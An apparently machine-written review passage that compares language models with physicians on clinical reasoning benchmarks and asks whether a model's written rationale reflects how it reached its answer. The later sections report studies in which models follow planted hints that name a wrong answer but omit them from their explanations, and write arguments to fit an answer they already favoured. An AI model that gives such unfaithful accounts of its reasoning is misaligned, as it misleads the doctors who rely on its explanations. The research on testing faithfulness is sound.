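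Brodeur and colleagues compared a model with physicians on Revised-IDEA, the 10-point scale for written reasoning on which their graders agreed almost perfectly. The 20 cases came from a virtual-patient teaching programme, and each had four stages, giving 80 responses.

| Writer | Responses with full marks, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 78 |
| GPT-4 | 47 |
| Attending physicians | 28 |
| Residents | 16 |

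The scores for GPT-4 and the physicians came from an earlier study, so the graders in this study marked only o1-preview's responses and could not compare them blind with physicians' responses. The prompt also asked o1-preview for a case summary, a ranked list of diagnoses and a justification, which cover most of the scale's criteria.

For 18 of the same cases, physicians had listed the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss at triage. The model included a median of 92% of these diagnoses, not significantly more than the attendings or the residents did. The gap in written reasoning therefore did not come with a clear gap in identifying dangerous diseases, though with only 18 cases, a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

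For HealthBench, OpenAI asked physicians to write their own responses and to improve on a model's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, physicians who wrote alone scored lowest, while those who edited responses from September 2024 models improved them. By April 2025, unedited responses from GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians. OpenAI cautions that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers to medical questions.

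*HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), the later version for clinicians, gave physicians better conditions by matching them to tasks by specialty and letting them use the web for as long as they liked. Physicians scored 43.7, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and the same model in OpenAI's workspace for clinicians scored 59.0, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. About 11 of the 15 points between physicians and the best system therefore came from the workspace, which includes a clinical search tool.

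OpenAI built both the benchmark and the winning system. But Hicks and colleagues deliberately included more of the conversations that recent OpenAI models handled badly, which should have lowered those models' scores relative to the physicians'.

The lead also extends to tasks where the model has to ask for information. Satalkin (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, compared the Doctorina system with eight physicians in 150 invented primary-care consultations in Polish. Doctorina scored 89.4 for its choice of tests and examinations and 83.7 for initial treatment, while the physicians scored 66.9 and 61.2. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports that Microsoft's system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, but this result covers only the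 diagnosis, not how well the system explained it.

### What do the ratings measure?

A physician who prefers one rationale to another may be responding to its logic, its polish or the number of points it covers. Buckley and colleagues refined CaBot on nine other cases, using physicians' feedback to make it sound more like a discussant. Their prompts discouraged bullet points and closing summaries, which might have revealed that a model wrote the text. This makes the blinding more convincing, but it also means that CaBot's style was tuned to physicians' preferences.

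Physicians had unlimited time on HealthBench Professional, so haste probably doesn't explain their lower scores. The same is true of a newer comparison in OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), where physicians again had unlimited time and could use the internet but not AI. A separate panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's responses higher on every criterion, including completeness and communication, where a fluent model has an obvious advantage. But the panel also found that the model less often made the substantive errors of missing warning signs or failing to ask for information it needed.

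The purpose of the physicians' texts matters more, because a discussant writes to teach and may spend a page on an instructive disease that the patient is unlikely to have. But Buckley and colleagues excluded cases where the discussant already knew the diagnosis, so these texts don't benefit from hindsight, unlike the case reports in MedCaseReasoning.

Graders also need enough knowledge to recognise better reasoning. Three of CaBot's five graders were still in training, yet they were judging experts chosen to present at a leading hospital. When Jin and colleagues studied GPT-4's answers to picture quizzes, physicians who knew more found more flaws in the model's rationales. A resident could miss a subtle error in CaBot's text, or mark down a discussant for leaving out a step any specialist would take for granted.

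All these comparisons start from text, which leaves out much of a doctor's reasoning. Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, interviewed Adam Rodman, a researcher on both the CaBot and o1 studies. Rodman says models are good at integrating information a physician has already gathered, but poor at the rest of the process, such as examining the patient or noticing hesitation in a voice.

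These limits make it unsafe to conclude that models reason better than physicians in general. But for written arguments about a prepared case, the evidence is strong enough to question using an individual physician's rationale as the upper limit. One task in CPC-Bench, Buckley and colleagues' benchmark, extracts the evidence for and against each diagnosis from the discussant's text and scores a model's recall and precision against that list. A sound argument that the discussant did not make therefore lowers the model's precision, even though physicians preferred CaBot's arguments to the discussants'.

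### Mistakes in the reference

The pneumonia rationale in MedThink-Bench has the more basic problem of treating a late-onset case as early-onset. Its third step gives *Staphylococcus aureus* as the most common cause in "non-ventilated early-onset" patients, but the man had been in hospital for a week. *Non-Intensive Care Unit Acquired Pneumonia*, a review of infections on ordinary wards, classes pneumonia that develops after five days as late-onset. Empendium's textbook chapter *Hospital-Acquired Pneumonia* uses a similar cutoff, after the first four days.

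*Microorganisms and clinical outcomes of early- and late-onset ventilator-associated pneumonia* notes that studies of patients on ventilators have set the cut-off between early and late onset anywhere from four to seven days. A week could just about count as early under the seven-day cut-off, though that comes from a different group of patients.

The label matters because the two kinds of infection tend to have different causes. The review of ward infections gives typical bacteria for each, which can be compared with the five options in the question:

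| Option | Typical early-onset cause | Typical late-onset cause |
|---|---|---|
| *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* | | Yes |
| *Streptococcus pneumoniae* | Yes | |
| *Mycobacterium tuberculosis* | | |
| *Haemophilus influenzae* | Yes | |
| *Staphylococcus aureus* | Yes, if methicillin works against it | Yes, if it resists methicillin |

Calling the infection early-onset weakens the physicians' argument because it makes Llama's answer, *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, more plausible. A better argument would be that *Staphylococcus aureus* is the only option typical of both early-onset and late-onset infections.

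The answer key may still be right. *Comparative study of the etiology of nosocomial bacteremic pneumonia*, based on ten years of cases at one institution, found that *Staphylococcus aureus* was the most common cause of hospital-acquired pneumonia in patients who had bacteria in their blood and were not on ventilators. So the physicians may have given the right answer for a partly wrong reason, which is the fault that grading a model's reasoning is supposed to catch.

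A guideline would not have settled the label either. *Management of Adults With Hospital-acquired and Ventilator-associated Pneumonia* (Kalil, Metersky and colleagues, 2016) gives the recommendations of two American medical societies. It counts five or more days in hospital as a risk factor for resistant bacteria only for patients on ventilators. For other patients, its table lists only intravenous antibiotics in the previous 90 days. *Microbial Etiology of Pneumonia* goes further and calls the division into early and late onset outdated.

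Suppose a model wrote that a week is too long for early onset, but chose *Staphylococcus aureus* because it is common at any stage. A strict judge could reject the third step because the model contradicts part of it, and the model would then score 2/3, the same as Llama, which chose the wrong bacterium. The first step is also doubtful, because it relies on a normal white-cell count.

The best estimate of how often references contain such mistakes comes from MedCaseReasoning, where reviewers did not approve the reasoning steps in 7% of 100 sampled cases (95% confidence interval 2% to 12%). At that rate, about 63 of the 897 test cases would have a faulty rationale, with the interval giving a range of 18 to 108. A single question covered both faithfulness to the report and clinical relevance, so a "no" could mean that o4-mini had misrepresented the clinicians or that the clinicians' reason was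 weak. Wu and colleagues advise against treating the reports as a "single gold standard".

For now, errors at this rate are a smaller problem than incomplete references. Even if every step in the faulty cases were wrong, a flawless model could still reach a recall of about 93%, well above DeepSeek-R1's 64%. But the errors could already change the ranking of two models only a few points apart.

### Panels and published evidence

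A group of physicians can set a standard that few of its members would meet alone. Twenty-five experts helped develop the management cases and scoring that Brodeur and colleagues used, and physicians working with ordinary reference materials scored a median of 34%. In HealthBench Professional, three or more physicians wrote and finalized each rubric, and physicians' own responses scored 43.7. Long checklists explain some of these low scores. Even so, a model can outscore individual doctors and still give answers that a group of doctors can judge.

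A panel works less well when its members share a mistake or none of them thinks of a good argument. Several physicians failed to catch the 28 criteria in HealthBench Professional that contradict clinical guidelines. Recruiting specialists in the disease should help with gaps in knowledge, but perhaps not with habits that a whole specialty shares.

Requiring a source for each step would make such mistakes easier to find. The physicians who wrote "early-onset" would have had to look up a definition. But graders would then have to judge how good the source is. Kalil and colleagues strongly recommend an antibiotic that works against *Staphylococcus aureus* for hospital-acquired pneumonia, while rating the evidence very low quality. They also want each hospital to base its treatment on the bacteria found locally, so the most likely cause can differ between hospitals. Sources also go out of date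 at different times. Their 2016 guideline dropped the category of "healthcare-associated pneumonia", which Empendium's chapter still defines.

A reference rationale could therefore list the source for each step, its date and the strength of its evidence. A grader could then give full credit to a model that departs from a weakly supported step and cites a better source. Someone would have to check the citation, because models often pick the wrong paper. When Buckley and colleagues removed the citations from 659 clinical claims, CaBot's ten suggestions included the original source for 54% of the claims, compared with 27% for o3 without the search tool.

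Measured data can sometimes replace physician opinion as the standard. In another experiment, Brodeur and colleagues asked o1-preview to estimate how likely a disease was before and after a test result, and compared its estimates with probabilities from scientific studies. They used the same probabilities to judge estimates from 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The model did about as well as GPT-4, except that it came closer to the study-based probabilities for a cardiac stress test. With this method, a model can score higher than physicians by being more accurate, but the experiment had only five cases, and many clinical judgments have no published probability to check against.

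### Correcting drafts and settling challenges

Physicians could also start from a model's rationale and improve it. If the model reasons better than they do, the reference keeps that better reasoning. The early HealthBench results support this approach, since physicians who edited a model's response did better than those who wrote their own from scratch.

The risk is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one sees first. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*, describes a trial in Lahore with 44 physicians who had each spent 20 hours learning about AI and how to check its output. They solved six written cases with an AI available for advice. Physicians whose AI gave accurate advice on every case averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. The others averaged 73.3%, after researchers planted errors in the AI's advice on three of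 the cases. If the errors affected only those three cases, scores on them fell by about 23 percentage points.

Showing physicians the basis for a model's advice may not protect them from its errors. Bihorac also cites a 2023 study of 457 clinicians whose accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw biased AI predictions about patients with acute respiratory failure. Highlighting the parts of the X-ray that the model had used did little to help. Developers also cannot count on suspicion of AI to keep reviewers alert. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty adopted advice at nearly the same rate whether they believed it came from an AI or a human specialist.

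When reviewers leave a draft unedited, as they did with 57.1% of DeepSeek-R1's drafts in ASCENT, they may have independently agreed with it or been swayed by it. To help distinguish the two, physicians could write down their own diagnosis and main reasons before opening the draft. Developers could also plant errors in a few drafts, as the researchers in Lahore did, and publish the share that reviewers caught.

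A safer approach is to start with the physicians' rationale and allow it to be revised where a model's reasoning differs. The model's output would identify each disputed step and give evidence, and physicians who had not written the rationale would decide between the two versions. They should not know which version came from the model. In the myeloma study by Moll and colleagues, 50 of the AI system's 115 departures from the reference exposed an error in it or a second defensible answer. Reviewing such differences focuses expert time on the steps most likely to need it, and each valid correction improves the reference for grading later models. This process can't uncover a mistake that the model shares with the physicians, and reviewers might sometimes choose the model's version because it is persuasive, even when the physicians' version is better.

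### Patient outcomes

Models could be graded against what eventually happens to the patient, which doesn't depend on how well anyone argued. Buckley and colleagues came close to using this standard when they gave a newer CaBot, running on GPT-5.4, the referral letters of 72 patients with undiagnosed diseases and compared its suggestions with the conclusions of the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American research programme. CaBot named the specific disease or gene for 46 patients (64%).

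Two details weaken this result. Only 26 of the 72 patients had received a diagnosis through the network's full evaluation, and for the other 46 the standard was the experts' leading hypothesis. Some letters already mentioned the diagnosis. In a subset of 26 letters that did not, CaBot named the disease or gene in only 8 (31%).

Outcomes also test a conclusion but not the reasons for it. A sputum culture from the man with pneumonia could have shown which bacterium he had, but not whether a week in hospital was a good reason to suspect it. To find that out, researchers would need records from many similar patients, showing the day each infection began and which bacterium grew.

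## Does a matching rationale show how the model reached its answer?

A rationale can be medically correct and convincing without being faithful to the process that produced the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that people can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so wouldn't need the explanation. They also advise against using human answers as the standard for faithfulness, since these reflect what people think a model should do, and the same objection applies to a physician's reference rationale.

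Two models could print the physicians' three steps for the pneumonia case word for word but reach the answer differently. One might infer the likely bacteria from the man's week in hospital. The other might have memorized the answer, E, from seeing the question in training, and then written a textbook argument for it. Any score based on the text would be the same for both. Telling them apart would require changing the case. If the man had fallen ill at home, the first model would probably switch to *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, while the second might still answer E.

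Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation simplifies the process it describes, so a researcher who tests enough inputs will nearly always find one where the explanation doesn't match the process. It is more useful to ask whether explanations are faithful enough for a particular model and task, or for a group of similar cases. *Lie to Me* (2026), summarising earlier experiments, likewise describes faithfulness as depending on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

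### Planting a cue

One way to test faithfulness is to add something to the question that should not affect the answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues did this with cues such as worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. According to a summary by Jiang and colleagues, the cues could influence a model's answers without ever appearing in its explanations.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested two cues on 100 MedQA questions with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Showing the models three examples with the answer at B had almost no effect, and they wrongly chose B only 1% to 2% of the time. When a sentence stated that a wrong option was correct, the models chose that option for 74% to 85% of the questions, and their accuracy fell from around 90% to between 13% and 26%.

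ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51 of 100 explanations, but followed the hint about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned it. A model trained to follow instructions can be expected to accept a user's hint. The problem is that when the explanation omits the hint, a doctor who sees only the explanation finds an argument for the wrong option and no sign of what prompted it.

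Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Afolabi and colleagues asked for only two to four sentences, which makes such omissions more likely. Zaman and Srivastava had three small models repeatedly explain their answers to non-medical questions. When the hint came from a "Stanford professor", one model had an almost 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. The other two stayed below 50%, and for less obvious hints, extra attempts made little difference.

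A 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts is less reassuring than it sounds, because a doctor normally reads only one explanation. A model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its explanations would nearly reach that figure (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89). Stronger evidence comes from another test, in which Zaman and Srivastava substituted three dots for explanations that omitted the hint. In many settings this changed more than 20% of the answers, so the explanations had influenced those answers despite leaving out the hint.

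Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found a similar mismatch without planting anything. They gave 15 models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions about facts such as locations and release dates. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether an Indian river lies south of an Argentine salt flat, and separately whether the salt flat lies south of the river. It answered no to both, comparing hemispheres in one explanation and arguing in the other that "south of" meant little for places on different continents.

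The share of pairs with such a systematic contradiction ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini. Arcuschin and colleagues also found signs of the bias inside a model before it began to write its reasoning, which suggests that it wrote some of the arguments to fit an answer it already favoured, though changing the word order might also have led a model to recall different facts. None of the questions were medical.

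### Removing a reason

In another experiment, reported in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), researchers cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and had it answer immediately. If the answer stopped changing early, the model had probably settled on its answer before writing the later sentences. The paper notes that reasoning written after that point can still be faithful, since a model could settle on an answer and then state its real reasons.

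Afolabi and colleagues applied a deletion test to their 100 medical questions:

1. The model answers in at most five steps, each with a reason and an exact quotation from the question.
2. The researchers black out one of the quoted passages and ask the question again.
3. They count the step as causal if the answer changes.
4. They restore the passage and repeat the process for the next step.

The result, which they call causal density, is the average share of steps that pass this test:

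$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{steps for question } i \text{ whose removal changes the answer}}{\text{all steps for question } i}$$

The share of steps that made a difference on their own was 0.10 for ChatGPT, 0.11 for Gemini and 0.12 for Claude. Jiang and colleagues describe the test as redacting reasoning steps, but it involved removing evidence from the question and letting the model reason afresh. It measures how much the answer depends on each finding, but doesn't directly show whether the written step had any effect.

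One of the paper's examples shows that a low figure is also hard to interpret. A six-month-old boy has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair, and some of his white blood cells contain large vacuoles with microbes inside. The answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, an inherited immune disorder, and the model gives one step for each of the three clues. Blacking out "recurrent bacterial infections" removes very little, because the next sentence mentions his hospital stays for bacterial infections. The silver hair and the vacuoles each point to the syndrome, so blacking out only one of them may not change the answer. A model that used all three clues as it described could therefore score 0 out of 3.

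A physician could get the same score, because exam questions often include several clues to one answer. To interpret the 10%, we would need to know how often physicians change their answers when the same passages are missing. Afolabi and colleagues call their figure a lower bound, since deleting one step at a time misses steps that matter in combination. But chance could have raised it, because they ran the models on default settings, under which answers can vary between runs.

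Deletions also corrected wrong answers more often than they made right answers wrong (31% versus 5% for ChatGPT), which the researchers interpret as likely evidence of unfaithful reasoning. This support is weak because ChatGPT had only eight wrong answers.

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which researchers corrupted the reasoning text of small open models, some of them built for medicine. Accuracy hardly changed, apart from shifts of 3 to 4 percentage points in two models that wrote very little reasoning. Accuracy can stay level while some answers become right and others become wrong, but another result also suggests that the reasoning does not show how the models reached their answers. When the researchers changed a clinically meaningful detail in the question, the reasoning mentioned the new detail in only 10.5% of cases.

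*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that removing any single step changed the answer less than 2% of the time across 486 medical questions. The paper calls reasoning "scaffolding" if writing it out greatly improves accuracy although no particular step is necessary, and "decoration" if it neither improves accuracy nor contains a necessary step. To tell them apart, researchers have to compare accuracy with and without the reasoning. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, asking for reasoning changed accuracy by at most one point for three models, including Qwen2.5-14B, and lowered it by 11 to 12 points for two others. Decoration seems the better description for those small models, though larger models may well be different.

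### Physicians also explain themselves afterwards

The physicians who wrote rationales for MedThink-Bench had the answer key, so their rationales don't record how they would have found the answers without it. Grading a model's rationale against theirs therefore compares one justification with another. Even a faithful account of how the model reached its answer might not match the physicians' rationale.

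Doctors can also be wrong about what influenced their own decisions. In 1993, Evans, Harries and colleagues tested this with 35 family doctors in and around Plymouth, England (*General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*). Each doctor rated how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug for 130 imaginary patients, who varied in 13 details. The researchers used regression to estimate how much each detail had affected each doctor's ratings, then asked the doctors which details had mattered.

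| Detail | Doctors who said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34) | Doctors whose ratings showed this effect (of 33) |
|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 34 | 31 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 |
| Evidence of hardened arteries | 28 | 6 |

The doctors often named factors that had little effect on their ratings, whereas the models in the hint experiment left out a factor that had a large effect. With 130 cases per doctor, the regression could have missed small effects. However, Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, investigated whether the statistical method had caused this kind of mismatch and concluded that it had not. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) suggests another explanation. The importance that 30 family doctors gave to each piece of information resembled how they had chosen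 what to look at, not how they had used it. A doctor who has read a family history can sincerely cite it even if it didn't change the decision.

Those studies concern prescribing, but diagnosis also involves thinking that a written rationale is likely to miss. According to *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, radiologists detected abnormalities in images with about 70% accuracy in a fifth of a second. An irrelevant similarity to a previous patient, such as the same occupation, could also influence a diagnosis, though few physicians would list it among their reasons.

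Experts also skip steps that students spell out. An expert may just think "sepsis" where a student traces an infection from a contaminated syringe through to each symptom. Experts still have the underlying knowledge, and Boshuizen and Schmidt (1992), in *On the Role of Biomedical Knowledge in Clinical Reasoning*, found it to be deeper in them than in less experienced people. *'Tell me what you know'* cites evidence that experienced people tend to spell out the skipped steps when they explain a concept. A physician who writes separate steps for a grader may therefore include some that they didn't consciously use in the diagnosis.

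Thinking aloud should give a closer record of a clinician's reasoning. *A think-aloud study to inform the design of radiograph interpretation practice* distinguishes it from introspection because people voice their thoughts while concentrating on the task. But thinking aloud can't capture thoughts that never reach awareness, and the senior clinicians in *Using theory to interpret how senior clinicians define, learn, and teach* describe much of their reasoning as automatic and unconscious.

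### When is a sound argument enough?

Perhaps faithfulness doesn't matter if the argument is good. In the gout case, a doctor can check the laboratory report for the urate crystals and the negative culture and decide whether they support the diagnosis. The argument is equally sound whether the model reasoned its way to gout or guessed. Doctors already accept a colleague's argument without asking whether the diagnosis first came from a hunch. Arcuschin and colleagues also think reasoning traces can help people assess a model's outputs, although they warn against taking the traces as a complete account of the process.

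A model's rationale can help in teaching even if it doesn't show how the model reached its answer. *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* describes experiments in which students learned the features of a disease with or without an explanation of what causes them. Those who had the explanation later diagnosed new cases more accurately. A teacher should still check a model's explanation before students use it, because a beginner may not notice an error.

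It also works for a second opinion if the doctor can see the patient's full record and has time to check it. Without the record, the doctor can't tell whether an argument has left out the finding that counts against it, even if every statement in the argument is true.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn that an explanation can help users without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust answers with highlighted content words and make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show how the model reasoned. Similarly, a rationale that matches the physicians' could indicate a correct answer without showing how the model reached it.

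The reply fails when a hospital wants to predict what a model will do with new patients. A doctor can confirm that one argument is sound, but the model may not apply the same reasoning to the next case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much explanations help with this kind of prediction. They used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, including ones on heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer. The two cases in a pair usually differed in no more than two details. A second model saw the first model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other, once with the explanation and once without. If $A$ is the share of correct predictions, the gain is

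$$G = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

$G$ is the share of prediction errors that explanations remove, so it is 0.33 if they raise correct predictions from 70% to 80%. Across 18 models, $G$ ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger, so a model's own explanation seems to carry some information specific to that model. A physician's rationale also comes from outside the model, so rewarding a model for matching one could remove some of that information from its explanations.

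Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predicting models got the answer wrong after reading them. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found no benefit from the ordinary explanations of two Qwen models. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the new explanations were specific, confident and often wrong. The results may differ because Mayne and colleagues mostly used yes-or-no questions about short lists of facts, while the later study looked at mistakes and unusual behaviour in open-ended conversations, which are probably closer to what a hospital most needs to predict.

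A hospital can test the model on altered cases instead of relying on its explanations. Jiang and colleagues describe MamaBench, which has 217 pairs of maternal and child health cases where changing one detail changes the correct diagnosis. Physicians' rationales could help build more tests like this because they list the findings that an answer should depend on.
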